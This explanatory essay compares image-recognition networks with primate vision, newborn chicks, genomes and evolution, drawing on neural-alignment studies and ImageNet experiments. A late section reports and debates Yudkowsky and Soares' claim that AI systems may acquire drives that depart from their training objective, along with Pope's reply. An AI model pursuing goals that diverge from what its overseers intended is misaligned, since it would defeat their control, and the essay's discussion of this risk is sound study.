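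To compare two networks, Huh and colleagues listed the ten nearest neighbours of each image according to each network and counted how many appeared on both lists. When they compared captions with pictures, the best score was about 0.16, or 1.6 shared neighbours out of ten. In a collection of roughly 1,000 images, two unrelated networks would share about 0.1 out of ten. The agreement is well above chance but far from complete, and Huh and colleagues left open whether it counts as strong.

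Fabian Gröger and colleagues (2026) found that the apparent convergence depends on the measure, because some measures rise with network size alone. Suppose two networks, each with p neurons, respond to n images with independent random numbers. Their responses are unrelated, but their linear CKA is about p/(p + n). With 1,000 images, that is 0.09 for 100 neurons, 0.50 for 1,000 and 0.91 for 10,000. Depth can also raise scores when researchers report the best match between any two layers, because deeper networks have more pairs to choose from.

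To correct for this, Gröger and colleagues repeatedly shuffled one network's representations, so that each was paired with the other network's representation of the wrong image. Any similarity that remained was an artefact, so they measured how far the real score exceeded it. After this correction, most of the convergence disappeared for measures such as CKA that compare the overall arrangement of the images. Agreement on nearest neighbours remained, even between vision and language models, but agreement on the distances to those neighbours did not. Two networks might therefore both place pictures of huskies close to pictures of malamutes, but differ in how close they place them and in where they place dogs relative to lorries.

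### From what networks learn to why they learn it

Huh and colleagues suggest that networks' representations converge because fewer representations work for many tasks than for one, larger networks are more likely to find a good representation, and training tends to produce simple solutions. The last reason relies on the simplicity bias, which theorists still lack a suitable way to measure, so convergence can't yet independently explain generalisation. Networks trained on similar photographs might also become alike because they learn the same regularities and shortcuts.

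Curve detectors recur in different networks, so they are unlikely to be an accident of the starting weights. They could still come from the statistics of photographs, from convolution or from the task of naming objects. Researchers can't tell which from the weights of a finished circuit, since the hand-set weights detect curves in much the same way without any training. To separate these causes, they have to change one and train again, as Ingrosso and Goldt did when they removed sharp edges from artificial images and local filters did not form.

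## Comparisons with animal and human vision

Comparing networks with animal brains is another way to separate these causes. Animal brains recognise many of the same objects as networks do, but nobody designed those brains or trained them on ImageNet. A feature found in both is therefore unlikely to be an accident of one network's construction. However, engineers built some of the resemblances into networks, and the argument doesn't apply to those.

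### A design borrowed from the visual cortex

From the late 1950s, David Hubel and Torsten Wiesel recorded the activity of single cells in the visual cortex of cats. Some cells, which they called simple, responded to an edge or bar of one orientation at one place. Others, which they called complex, also preferred one orientation but kept responding when the bar moved a little. Hubel and Wiesel suggested that a complex cell receives input from several simple cells that prefer the same orientation at neighbouring positions. In the eight-pixel row used earlier to explain convolution, each response of the difference filter is like the response of a simple cell, and the maximum over a block of responses is like the response of a complex cell.

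Kunihiko Fukushima turned this idea into a network, the neocognitron, in 1980. It alternated layers of S-cells, which detected a pattern in a small window, with layers of C-cells, which responded if any of a group of S-cells did. S-cells of the same type shared weights. The neocognitron learned without labels, by strengthening the connections of whichever cells responded most. In 1989 Yann LeCun and colleagues trained a network with a similar layout by backpropagation, and AlexNet descends from that work. Max pooling also came from a model of the primate visual system, according to *Deep Neural Networks Rival the Representation of Primate IT Cortex* (2014).

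Small windows, repeated filters, pooling and a sequence of stages therefore resemble biological vision by design, but only loosely. The neuroscience blog post *Is early vision like a convolutional neural net?* (xcorr, 2021) calls weight sharing a crude approximation of how the cortex is laid out. The cortex has no known way of copying a connection's strength to every other position, and it devotes far more cells to the centre of gaze than to the edges of the visual field.

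Training gave AlexNet its edge filters and determined what its later layers respond to. To test whether those later layers also resemble the brain, researchers need a way to compare thousands of artificial units with a few hundred recorded neurons.

### Predicting recordings from a network

The usual method is to show the same images to an animal and a network, then try to predict the animal's recorded responses from the activity in one of the network's layers. Let X be a table of the layer's activity, with a row for each image and a column for each unit, and let Y be the same kind of table for the recorded neurons. A program looks for the weights W that minimise

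‖Y − XW‖² + λ‖W‖²,

where the second term penalises large weights to limit overfitting. The score is the correlation between predicted and actual responses to images that played no part in the fitting.

Gokce and Schrimpf (2024), in *Scaling Laws for Task-Optimized Models of the Primate Visual Ventral Stream*, apply a version of this to four areas that process a picture roughly in sequence: V1, V2, V4 and the inferotemporal cortex (IT), where many neurons respond to whole objects. For V4 and IT, they use monkeys' responses to 2,560 images, recorded at 88 electrodes in V4 and 168 in IT. They fit the weights on 90% of the images, test them on the rest, and repeat this ten times. A neuron's response to the same picture varies from one viewing to the next, so they divide each score by the highest score this noise allows. For example, if noise limits any prediction to a correlation of 0.8, a measured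 correlation of 0.6 counts as 0.75.

In 2014 Daniel Yamins and colleagues reported that networks which classified objects more accurately also predicted neural responses in IT better. This early work also found that late layers predicted IT best and middle layers predicted V4 best, according to *Monkey upload* (2026). Linsley, Feng and Serre (2025) note in *Better artificial intelligence does not mean better models of biology* that a network trained only to classify objects predicted the neurons better than one trained directly to predict them. Many neuroscientists concluded that the need to recognise objects had shaped this part of the brain, and that better classifiers would be better models of it.

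### Better classifiers, worse predictors

The second conclusion has not held up. On Brain-Score, a public ranking of models by how well they match recordings and behaviour, the best predictions of IT improved until networks reached about 70% accuracy on ImageNet, where the predictions explained about half of the variance in the neurons' responses. Linsley and colleagues found that the best predictions got worse among more accurate networks. EVA-02, which is more accurate than the human participants in one careful relabelling of ImageNet, predicted IT no better than a small network from 2019.

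An earlier study, *Performance-optimized deep neural networks are evolving into worse models* (Linsley, Rodriguez and colleagues, 2023), suggests that highly accurate networks respond to different parts of an image than neurons do. Two monkeys looked at many points in each photograph, so the researchers could map how strongly the monkeys' neurons responded to each part of it. Of 135 networks, one with 74.3% accuracy on ImageNet predicted these maps as well as one with 84.9%. The neurons responded to faces, to other objects and to surroundings that often go with faces. In highly accurate networks, the units that best fitted the neurons responded strongly to the background instead.

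The researchers then trained six networks with an extra term in the loss, which penalised differences between the pixels that most influenced the network's decision and the regions that people had marked as important for recognising the object. These networks predicted the neurons' responses significantly better than any of the others. Since their architectures were ordinary, the mismatch was probably due more to training than to architecture. But the recordings cover only 95 neurons and 28 photographs, and the neurons came from areas chosen for their response to faces.

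Networks downloaded from public collections also differ in many ways at once. Gokce and Schrimpf avoided this by training over 600 networks themselves, varying the architecture, the number of weights and the number of images, from one per category up to the full collection. They also measured behavioural alignment, which is how closely a network's pattern of confusions between objects matches that of primates. If C is the computing used in training, in units of 10¹³ operations, the fitted curves are

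behaviour: 1 − 1.4 C^(−0.06)

neurons: 0.48 − 0.55 C^(−0.16).

As C grows, the score for neurons, averaged over the four areas, levels off at 0.48. The score for behaviour approaches a perfect 1, but so slowly that halving the remaining distance would take about 100,000 times as much computing. Gokce and Schrimpf warn that the curves may not hold outside the range they tested.

They therefore found a plateau, whereas Linsley and colleagues found a decline. The decline may come from recent training recipes rather than from accuracy, since the controlled networks didn't show it. Either way, getting better at recognising objects no longer makes a network better at predicting the visual cortex.

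### Training, images and wiring

In *Disentangling the Factors of Convergence between Brains and Computer Vision Models*, Raugel, Szafraniec and colleagues (2025) varied the training more widely and compared the resulting models with human brains. They used DINOv3, a family of vision transformers that learn without labels. They located brain activity using scans of eight people and timed it using magnetic recordings from four others.

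Before training, the largest network's predictions had an average correlation of 0.03 with activity across the cortex. After training, the average was 0.09, and the correlation at the best location was 0.45. In the untrained network, the deepest layers best matched the earliest brain responses, the reverse of what one would expect if the brain and the network processed images in similar stages. After training, early layers matched early responses and late layers matched late ones. Training produced this correspondence, which a stack of layers doesn't guarantee.

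The training images also mattered. Raugel and colleagues trained the same transformer on 10 million ordinary photographs, 10 million satellite images or 10 million microscope images of cells. Training on any of the three made it more brain-like, but the photographs had the largest effect. Gokce and Schrimpf found that training on handwritten digits hardly changed the alignment.

Enlarging DINOv3 from 21 million weights to 1.1 billion still raised the average correlation slightly, from 0.096 to 0.107. Most of the gain came from regions beyond the visual areas that Gokce and Schrimpf studied, so the two results are compatible. The regions that the network took longest to match were also those that expand most between infancy and adulthood. Raugel and colleagues suggest that training may mimic the brain's development, but they compared the networks only with adult brains, and a correlation across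 a dozen or so regions is weak evidence.

Some of the resemblance appears without training. Atlas Kazemian, Eric Elmoznino and Michael Bonner (2025) greatly increased the number of random features in the last layer of untrained convolutional networks, transformers and fully connected networks, then compared the networks with recordings of brain activity from monkeys and humans. ScienceBlog's *Brain-Like AI Emerges Without Training Data in New Study* reports that the widened convolutional networks predicted activity in the monkey inferior temporal (IT) cortex about as well as a trained AlexNet in some cases. In humans, they came close to AlexNet in early visual areas and reached about 70% of its performance in higher ones. The transformers and fully connected networks remained well behind.

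Shuffling the pixels, so that each filter received scattered points instead of a patch, removed much of the advantage. Removing the nonlinear units did too. Locality, which Fukushima took from the cortex, evidently accounts for part of the match. The best untrained network was still far worse than AlexNet at classifying scenes, so a network can predict neurons' responses well without being good at recognition.

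*Cognitive Neural Architecture Search Reveals Hierarchical Entailment* reports random-weight networks that score higher on brain alignment than trained classifiers. An evolutionary search had selected these networks' architectures for brain alignment, so brain recordings shaped the networks even though their weights were not trained on images.

### Does good prediction mean a shared mechanism?

In 2023 Jeffrey Bowers and colleagues argued in the journal *Behavioral and Brain Sciences* that these scores are weak evidence of whether brains and networks work alike. Many properties occur together in a collection of photographs, so a network can predict a neuron's response using a property the neuron doesn't respond to. They recommended experiments that vary one property at a time, and listed many findings from such experiments in psychology that networks fail to reproduce.

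Suppose a neuron responds to faces and a network unit responds to anything round. If half of the photographs contain faces and the two responses agree on 95% of the pictures, their correlation is 0.9. Adding plates, clocks and faces half-hidden by scarves until the responses agree on only half of the pictures lowers the correlation to zero. Judged on the first set alone, the unit would look like an excellent model of the neuron, even though it detects roundness rather than faces.

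The linear fit is another difficulty, because it can combine units in whatever way improves the prediction. *High-performing neural network models of visual cortex benefit from high latent dimensionality* (Elmoznino and Bonner, 2024) reports that networks whose responses to images vary in more independent ways tend to predict the cortex better. A high score may therefore partly reflect how many different features the fit can use.

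The journal published replies alongside the article. James DiCarlo, Yamins and others answered that a theory of vision must make predictions for actual images, which networks do and most rival theories in psychology don't. Tal Golan and colleagues argued that networks are a language for stating hypotheses, so the failure of today's networks counts against the particular hypotheses they express, not against the whole approach.

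Bowers and colleagues seem right about what the scores show, and the untrained networks are the best evidence for their position. An untrained network that can barely classify scenes has not learned the brain's way of recognising objects, however well it predicts IT. But the replies are right that networks can be given harder tests. Researchers have used networks to design artificial images that activate neurons in the visual cortex more strongly than natural images normally do. A model that relied on an incidental property of photographs would be unlikely to achieve this. Success shows that the network captures what excites the neuron, but not that the neuron's inputs perform the same calculation.

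Some harder tests reveal differences. The maps of monkeys' responses showed that the networks relied on backgrounds. *Self-supervised learning yields representational signatures of category-selective cortex* (2026) found that networks tolerated changes in an object's size less well than human brains do, although their training included crops showing from 8% to 100% of an image.

### Raising chicks and networks in the same room

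Networks also seem to need far more experience than animals. DINOv3 needed roughly 800 million images to reach half of its final similarity to the brain, whereas a newborn chick can learn to recognise an object from new angles in an enclosure that contains nothing else. In *Parallel development of object recognition in newborn chicks and deep neural networks*, Pandey, Lee and colleagues (2024) tested whether networks could also learn this from the chicks' visual input.

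The animal data came from an earlier experiment by Justin Wood, one of the team, with 35 chicks that hatched in darkness. For a week, each chick lived alone with a screen showing one virtual object rotating back and forth through 60 degrees. In the second week, one screen showed this object from 12 ranges of viewpoint, 11 of them new, and another showed an unfamiliar object. Chicks treat the first object they see much as they would a parent, so the time they spent near each screen indicated whether they recognised the original object. They recognised it from both familiar and new viewpoints.

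Pandey and colleagues rebuilt the enclosure in a video game engine and recorded what a simulated animal would see as it moved around. They trained convolutional networks on 10,000 of these images without labels and froze the weights. They then fitted a linear classifier to identify which of the two objects was shown, and tested it on viewpoints that were not in its training data. Accuracy ranged from 68.5% to 82.6% depending on how the network was trained, compared with 50% for guessing.

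Some of the accuracy again comes from the wiring. An untrained convolutional network with 34 layers scored 76.1%. One with 10 layers scored 60.1% untrained and 88.9% after the best training. The team therefore tried a network with only four layers, which was almost at chance before training (52.5%). They trained it to give similar representations to images that followed one another within about 300 milliseconds, since these usually show the same object from slightly different angles. This raised its accuracy to 77.2%. Transformers without convolution also learned the task when trained this way.

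Most of the networks trained on image sequences also did worse on roughly the same viewpoints as the chicks did. There is other evidence that chicks rely on timing. When an object moves too fast or jerkily, they don't learn to recognise it properly from new angles.

A chick receives many images in a week, even with only one object to look at. If the brain takes in ten images a second, as Pandey and colleagues assume for a rough comparison, a chick that sleeps half the time gets about 3 million images in its first week. The networks received at most 80,000. On this evidence, a greater need for data does not fully explain how networks differ from chicks.

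The comparison has two weaknesses. In the main tests, the classifier received labelled images of both objects from 11 of the 12 viewpoint ranges, whereas each chick had seen only one object from one range, without labels. Pandey and colleagues addressed this by training a second part of the network to reconstruct images of the familiar object only. It reconstructed the unfamiliar object less accurately in four of the five networks tested, so these networks could tell the objects apart without the labels and extra images. The task is also much easier than ImageNet because it involves only two objects in a bare room. Networks trained on video from adults' daily lives performed about as well as those trained in the simulated enclosure.

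### Video from a child's viewpoint

Training networks on video from cameras worn on children's heads brings the comparison closer to ordinary human vision. Emin Orhan and Brenden Lake (2024) trained networks without labels on about 200 hours of video from one child, recorded over two years. The 200 hours equal less than three weeks of a small child's waking life. On average, their best networks reached about 70% of the performance of a strong network trained on ImageNet. Wai Keen Vong and colleagues (2024) trained a network on 61 hours of video from one child and the accompanying speech, and it learned to match many everyday words to pictures of the objects they name.

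Pandey and colleagues cite related work in which networks trained on children's video predicted activity in several visual areas about as well as networks trained with labels. *Infants have rich visual categories in ventrotemporal cortex* (2026) reports brain scans of two-month-olds in which activity already differed between at least a few categories of object, long before the infants could have learned the names of those categories. These results suggest that labels aren't needed to learn useful features, though the tests of the child-trained networks still used labels to read the features out. The results also don't show how much of the infants' ability was present at birth.

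### Could a brain use backpropagation?

Even a network trained on exactly what an animal had seen might learn by a different method from the animal's. In the two-weight network used earlier, the slope of the loss with respect to a is b(ab − 1), where ab − 1 is the error. The correct change to a therefore depends on both the error and b, the strength of a later connection. In a large network, backpropagation sends errors backwards through the same weights that carried the signals forwards. Connections between biological neurons transmit in one direction, and there is no known way for the strengths of later connections to be signalled back to a neuron.

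There may be ways around this. In 2016 Timothy Lillicrap and colleagues showed that small networks can learn even when fixed random weights carry the errors backwards, because the forward weights gradually adapt to the fixed ones. Sergey Bartunov and colleagues (2018) found that this and similar methods did much worse than backpropagation on ImageNet. In 2019 Mohamed Akrout and colleagues came close to backpropagation's accuracy with a rule that trains separate backward connections to match the forward ones. It is not known whether anything in the cortex follows such a rule.

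Another approach is to give each part of the network its own objective. Pandey and colleagues trained networks in which no error signal passed from one block of layers to another, and these networks matched the chicks on the viewpoint test. Errors still had to travel back through the few layers inside each block, so the experiment removes most, but not all, of the biological problem.

The alignment scores don't show which of these possibilities is right. Networks trained with and without labels get similar scores, and random convolutional networks come surprisingly close, so a match with the cortex doesn't identify the procedure that produced it. Still, the unplanned resemblances suggest that natural images and the task of recognition limit which solutions work. Edge detectors are the clearest example. Sparse coding finds them without labels and AlexNet found them by backpropagation from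 labels, so their presence in the cortex is a clue to the structure of images but not evidence that the brain used either method.

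## Comparisons with evolution

Natural selection could also have put edge detectors in the cortex. Like gradient descent, it makes small changes to many parameters and tends to keep the changes that improve some measure of success. Neither process needs a designer who understands the result. Some researchers use this resemblance to explain why networks work, and others use it to predict what goals a trained system might acquire.

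### How close the analogy is

Part of the resemblance is mathematical. In 1979 the geneticist Russell Lande derived an equation for how selection changes the average traits z̄ of a population from one generation to the next:

Δz̄ = G ∇ln W̄

W̄ is the population's average fitness, ∇ln W̄ lists how fast its logarithm rises with each trait, and G is a table of how much heritable variation the traits have. Selection therefore moves traits up a slope, as gradient descent moves weights down one, with heritable variation acting as the step size. Stephen Whitelam and colleagues showed in 2021 that if a program mutates a network's weights at random and keeps the better versions, the weights follow gradient descent plus noise when the mutations are small.

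However, selection has to find the slope by trial and error. *Functional symmetry and reproducibility of the evolutionary process* uses a network trained by selection as a model of evolution. In each round, a program makes two altered copies of the network, adding random amounts to all the weights in one and subtracting the same amounts in the other. It then tests the original and both copies on 100 symbols and keeps the best. If the changes are small, one of the copies is almost always slightly better, but a random direction in a space of d weights has only about 0.8/√d of its length along the steepest slope. For a network with AlexNet's 60 million weights, a gradient step of the same length would reduce the loss about 10,000 times as much.

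Evolution makes up for this by trying many variants at once in a population, and sexual reproduction combines useful mutations from different individuals. Ordinary training has a single network and no offspring, so it lacks the replicating units that *Novelty and imitation within the brain* lists, along with hereditary variation and selection, as ingredients of any Darwinian process. Erden and Faltings (2025), in *On the Parallels Between Evolutionary Theory and the State of AI*, suggest treating the random starting weights as the variation and gradient descent as the selection, but note that training never renews the variation. Even this overstates the resemblance, because gradient descent can produce values that were not in the starting pool, as when the earlier two-weight network goes from (0.1, 0) to nearly (1, 1).

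The objective also differs. Training usually minimises a fixed loss on a fixed collection of images, whereas an animal's fitness depends on predators and rivals that are also evolving. Lande's equation describes a population climbing towards higher average fitness only if an individual's fitness doesn't depend on how common its traits are. Another difference is that selection changes the brain's wiring only through the genome, while gradient descent adjusts every connection directly.

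### Direct fit

Hasson, Nastase and Goldstein (2020), in *Direct-fit to nature*, use the analogy with evolution to explain both brains and networks. They argue that a system with millions of adjustable connections can behave well without learning any rule that a person would recognise, as long as it fits enough varied examples. In this process, which they call direct fit, the system handles a new case by interpolation, which means treating it like similar examples it has already fitted.

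To demonstrate this, they trained a network with about 180,600 weights on 10,000 noisy points from a sine curve, with x between −5 and 5. The network predicted new points in that range as well as the true formula did, but failed outside it. They then replaced the curve outside the range with a random walk, a wiggly line that follows no formula, and trained the same network on 30,000 points between −15 and 15. It now predicted well over the whole wider range, including the parts where the sine formula no longer applied. The network's inability to extrapolate mattered less because its training data covered a wider range.

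Hasson and colleagues' main visual example is FaceNet, a face-recognition network that Google trained on 200 million pictures of 8 million people. It reaches 95–99% accuracy on standard tests and works on people who were not in its training pictures. Hasson and colleagues expect that the same network would recognise East Asian faces poorly if it were trained only on Western ones.

The comparison with evolution is most useful for deciding what would count as understanding a network. Evolutionary theory is simple, although the organisms it explains are intricate and nobody can predict which will evolve next. Hasson and colleagues think a network's architecture, learning rule and objective can likewise explain it, even if nobody can interpret its weights. This is a fair reply to the complaint that networks are black boxes, but it doesn't help predict which features a network will learn or how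 many mistakes it will make.

Dense sampling is also much easier on a line than in the space of possible photographs, because of the curse of dimensionality. Deep networks can learn the artificial grammars from a tiny fraction of the possible inputs. They succeed because they learn which inputs to treat as similar, and a theory needs to explain how they learn this.

Randall Balestriero, Jerome Pesenti and Yann LeCun objected in 2021 that new images almost never lie in the region enclosed by the training images, so recognising them is extrapolation in the usual geometric sense. Hasson and colleagues can answer that closeness should be measured in the network's learned representation, but then nobody can tell which images require only interpolation until the network has been trained.

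"Direct Fit to Nature" lists five requirements for direct fit: a structured world, dense and wide sampling, a high-dimensional encoding, the right objective and effective regularisation. It points out that a network fitted to random labels fails on new images because the world it learned from has no structure. That is correct, but a theory of generalisation has to specify what structure the world needs and what makes regularisation effective, and the list does not.

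They also go too far in treating any understandable rule inside a network as incidental. Working from such a rule, researchers set the weights of a curve-detecting circuit by hand, and it behaved much like the trained original.

### What animals inherit

*A critique of pure learning and what artificial neural networks can learn from animal brains* (Zador, 2019) argues that the usual comparison between training a network and learning in an animal is wrong. One system for answering questions about pictures was trained on more than 10 million labelled examples. To get that many labels in a year, a child would have to ask a question every three seconds, day and night. Many animals have far less time to learn. A colt can walk within hours of birth, and spiders hatch ready to hunt.

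Zador concludes that much animal behaviour is innate. For instance, closely related species of deer mice dig very different burrows, and pups raised by foster mothers of another species still dig like their biological parents. He describes two nested loops, in which evolution shapes the brain's initial wiring and learning adjusts it during a lifetime. When a network starts from random weights, its training has to do the job of both loops, so "supervised evolution" would describe it about as well as "supervised learning".

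This could explain why networks need so many examples, but it doesn't measure how much of vision is inherited. Zador cites evidence that monkeys raised without seeing faces prefer faces when they first encounter them. Hasson and colleagues cite a 2017 experiment by Michael Arcaro and others, in which monkeys raised without seeing faces failed to develop the usual face-selective areas of the brain. These findings can both be true if monkeys inherit a preference for looking at faces and experience builds the rest. The two papers disagree less than their titles suggest, since Hasson and colleagues accept that evolution tunes the brain's wiring and mainly reject innate knowledge of explicit rules. The newborn-chick experiments suggest that animals can learn more from a little experience than Zador's argument implies.

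The genome's size also limits what animals can inherit. The human genome has about 3 billion letters of two bits each, or 6 billion bits. The brain has about 10¹⁴ connections, and naming the target of each one among 10¹¹ neurons takes about 37 bits, for a total of 3.7 × 10¹⁵ bits. The genome is therefore about 600,000 times too small to list the connections, even if it did nothing else, so it has to contain rules for growing them. The worm *C. elegans* is an exception because it has only 302 neurons, few enough for its genome to be able to list every connection.

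The genome could hold the weights of a decent object recogniser. AlexNet's 60 million weights take up about 1.9 billion bits at 32 bits each, less than a third of the genome's capacity. The obstacle to inheriting such a recogniser is that mammals have no known mechanism for copying millions of individual connection strengths from their genes.

### Networks grown from a small genome

Zador suggests that the limit might be useful, because short wiring rules may generalise better than a long list of connections. *Encoding innate ability through a genomic bottleneck* (Shuvaev, Lachi and colleagues, 2024) tested this idea with two kinds of network. A large network recognises images, and much smaller "genomic" networks generate its weights. In the digit-recognition experiment, each unit of the large network has a ten-bit label. A genomic network takes the labels of two units and outputs the weight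 of the connection between them.

A program first trains the large network briefly on images, then adjusts the genomic networks to reproduce the resulting weights. It uses the adjusted genomic networks to generate a new large network and repeats the cycle, 500 times for the handwritten digits. The table shows how well the generated networks did on new images before any further training.

| Images | Weights in large network | Compression | Accuracy at "birth" | Accuracy after ordinary training |
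|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST digits | 636,010 | 322-fold | 94% | 98% |
| MNIST digits | 636,010 | 1,038-fold | 79% | 98% |
| CIFAR-10 photographs | about 1.4 million | 92-fold | 76% | 89% |

Shuffling the generated digit weights reduced accuracy to chance, so the genomic networks had encoded a specific arrangement of weights and not just a good range of values. The digit network's filters also looked more like edge detectors than an ordinary network's filters, which resembled whole digits. However, the binary labels for pixels contained their coordinates, so the genomic network had some information about the image's layout from the start.

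The generated CIFAR-10 networks started with higher accuracy but learned no faster than randomly initialised ones that had reached the same level. Compression did not always help with a new task. A network generated for digits learned to recognise clothing slightly more slowly than one with random weights. Compression helped more when Shuvaev and colleagues transferred only the first layer of a CIFAR-10 network to a network for reading house numbers. The compressed version reached 50% accuracy after 3.2 passes through the data, compared with 4.8 for the uncompressed version. Transferring the last two layers slowed learning.

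The experiment shows that a short set of rules can encode a working recogniser, but not that natural selection would find one. Gradient descent trained both kinds of network, and each generation passed on what it had learned. Animals can't pass on learned connection strengths in this way. The brain would also need compression hundreds of times stronger than the experiment achieved.

Compression gives only a weak guarantee of generalisation here. The network compressed 322-fold needs 1,973 numbers, or about 63,000 bits at 32 bits each. For 60,000 training images, the description-length bound from the discussion of generalisation adds a penalty of about 60 percentage points, ten times the network's actual error of 6%. *Distilling a Modular Reservoir Through a Genomic Bottleneck* (2026) extends the method to recurrent networks, which feed their activity back into themselves. It finds compressed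 solutions that perform as well as directly trained ones, but it doesn't test image recognition.

### Evolving the starting weights

Midler and Pan Vazquez (2025), in *Evolution imposes an inductive bias that alters and accelerates learning dynamics*, kept evolution and learning separate. In each generation, their program trained a population of networks by gradient descent and picked the ones that did best afterwards. The offspring inherited their parents' weights from before training, with small random mutations. Selection could therefore favour networks that learned well, but nothing they learned passed to the next generation.

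The networks had to learn facts about a small set of plants and animals, such as that a canary can fly. With ordinary starting weights, a network needed an average of 1,597 passes through the data. After 4,000 generations of evolution, it needed 148, though its accuracy before training had not improved. This is the reverse of the genomic bottleneck result, where networks began well but learned no faster.

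The gain may come simply from larger starting weights, not from an evolved readiness to learn. The original starting weights lay between −0.1 and 0.1, and each generation added random changes of about 0.01. Over 4,000 generations, these would typically add up to about 0.6 even without selection. Networks with larger starting weights escape the slow early phase of training sooner and are less likely to learn strong patterns before weak ones. Consistent with this, Midler and Pan Vazquez found that their evolved networks learned broad and fine categories together instead of in order. A good control would be to train networks from random starting weights of the same size as the evolved ones.

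Evolving the faster learners also took about 40 million passes, with 100 networks per generation and 100 passes per network, to save about 1,450. The researchers then tested the networks on the same task they had evolved on. On a second task, balancing a pole, the evolved networks did no better than untrained ones. The experiment supports the idea that selection can favour fast learning even when offspring do not inherit what their parents learned, but it offers little evidence about how animals come to learn many different things quickly.

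### Eyes as a test case

Biologists have estimated that eyes evolved independently at least 40 times. Octopuses and vertebrates both have single-lens eyes, although their last common ancestor had at most very simple eyes. This seems similar to the way curve detectors recur in separately trained networks, and both cases raise the question of how far the problem determines the solution.

Dan-Eric Nilsson and Susanne Pelger calculated in 1994 how long it would take a flat patch of light-sensitive cells to evolve into an eye with a lens. In their sequence, the patch sinks into a cup, the cup's opening narrows, and a lens forms in the opening. They divided this path into steps that each changed some length or density by 1% and sharpened the image. The whole path took 1,829 steps, which would multiply a single length by 1.01¹⁸²⁹, or about 80 million.

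They then assumed that half of the variation in each trait was heritable, that individuals differed by about 1%, and that selection was weak (an intensity of 0.01). Each generation then changes the trait by

0.5 × 0.01 × 0.01 = 0.00005,

or 0.005%. At that rate, the eye takes about 364,000 generations, which is less than 400,000 years for an animal that breeds once a year.

Nilsson and Pelger chose the path themselves, so their calculation was not a computer simulation of evolution, although popular accounts often call it one. They also started with working light-sensitive cells and left out the evolution of a brain that could use a sharper image. The calculation shows that there is a path on which every step improves the eye, which in training terms is a downhill route. It does not show that a blind process would find that route.

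In 2025 Kushagra Tiwary and colleagues, including Nilsson, used simulated evolution to search for eye designs. Their virtual animals had genes for the position and optics of their eyes and for the neural network that processed what they saw, and the animals also learned during their lifetimes. Animals that had to find their way through a maze evolved many simple eyes spread around the body, somewhat like an insect's compound eye. Those that had to tell objects apart evolved sharp, camera-like eyes. When mutations could alter the optics, lenses evolved because they let an eye collect more light without blurring the image.

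Changing the task and rerunning evolution can test why one kind of eye appears instead of another, which fossils can't. But the researchers chose which parts could vary, just as a network's designers choose its architecture. Natural eyes also share some of their starting materials. Erden and Faltings describe an experiment in which altering the genes that regulate eye development in fruit flies produced eye-like structures on their wings. Evolution can reuse an inherited genetic programme like this one, so eyes that evolved repeatedly, like similar networks trained on similar photographs, are not fully independent evidence that only one good solution exists.

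### Simple forms from random mutations

Evolution may also favour simple structures before selection acts. Suppose a genome has 20 binary digits, and development follows them as instructions until it reaches a command to stop. If the first eight digits fully specify a simple shape, the other 12 can take any values, so 4,096 genomes produce that shape. Only one genome produces a shape that needs all 20 digits, so random mutation will produce the simple shape 4,096 times as often.

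In 2022, Iain Johnston and colleagues found this kind of bias in the folded shapes of RNA molecules, in clusters of proteins and in a model of gene regulation. Simple and symmetric forms were far more common than complex ones, and frequency fell roughly exponentially as complexity increased. Ard Louis, one of the team, also worked on the experiments in which networks with random weights mostly computed simple functions. In both the biological systems and the networks, many parameter settings give the same simple result.

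This parallel is more informative than the general comparison between selection and training because it makes a measurable prediction about what a random change will produce. It could explain why symmetry is common in biology even where it brings no special advantage. But evolution works from random mutations, whereas gradient descent calculates each step from the slope of the loss. The frequency of simple functions among random weights matters for training only to the extent that training ends up at typical solutions, as the volume hypothesis proposes. The bias does not explain why simple forms are useful in either case.

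### Do systems pursue what selected them?

In their 2025 book on AI safety, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares use the comparison with evolution to warn about the goals AI systems may acquire. Natural selection favoured traits that spread genes, but it produced people who want sweet food and sex, which tended to go with reproduction in the past. People later invented artificial sweeteners and contraceptives, which let them satisfy these desires without spreading their genes. Yudkowsky and Soares expect powerful AI systems to acquire drives that similarly fit the training objective during training but lead away from it when the systems have new options.

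Quintin Pope, an AI researcher, replied to earlier versions of this argument in 2023. He pointed out that evolution shaped people's values only indirectly, through a genome that builds a brain with certain learning rules and sources of reward. Each person's values then develop through experience. Gradient descent changes the trained system itself, so Pope considers learning within a lifetime the better comparison. He also denies that a modern taste for ice cream shows a trained system failing in new conditions. People who love ice cream grew up with it and found eating it rewarding, so they resemble a network trained on different data more than an old network put to a new use.

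Pope is right about the mechanism, and Zador's arithmetic supports him, since a genome far too small to list a brain's connections can't specify a person's values in detail either. This undermines any attempt to predict from human history how badly or how suddenly an AI system's goals will diverge. But Pope's preferred analogy is also incomplete, because if Zador is right, a network that starts from random weights must acquire during training what animals get from evolution and experience together.

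The objection does not refute a weaker claim, that success on a measure doesn't guarantee that a system has adopted the measure as its goal. Learning within a lifetime also illustrates this, since a child who finds sweetness rewarding comes to want ice cream, not reward in the abstract. Image networks show more directly that what a system learns can differ from what training measures. The network that learned to tell aeroplanes from trucks by a small star in the corner satisfied its training objective almost perfectly. However, it had learned a cue, and relying on the wrong cue is very different from pursuing the wrong goal.

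## Where recognition fails and what the failures say about the explanations

Relying on the star in the corner caused no visible errors because the test pictures contained it too. A bad cue causes mistakes only when conditions change, so mistakes under changed conditions are good evidence of what a network has learned. Networks have become much better at handling such changes, known as distribution shift, but small deliberate changes to an image, called adversarial attacks, still fool nearly all of them.

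### A second test set for ImageNet

In *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?* (2019), Recht, Roelofs and colleagues measured the effect of a very small distribution shift by rebuilding ImageNet's test set as faithfully as they could. They drew photographs from the same website and roughly the same years, asked paid workers to check the labels under the original instructions, and kept 10,000 pictures. Every classifier they tested did worse on these pictures than on the original test set. AlexNet's accuracy fell from 56.5% to 44.0%, and the most accurate network's fell from 82.9% to 72.2%.

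Sampling error is only about one point either way, so bad luck can't explain the drop. Another suspicion was that researchers had spent years tuning their networks to the old test set. In that case, recent networks should have gained little on new photographs. Instead, the accuracies followed a straight line:

new accuracy = 1.11 × old accuracy − 20.2 points

Each percentage point gained on the old photographs thus corresponded to a gain of slightly more than one point on the new ones. Recht and colleagues think the new photographs were a little harder. When they kept only the easiest candidates, the models scored almost exactly as they had on the old photographs. Small differences in how people select photographs can therefore change measured accuracy as much as several years of research.

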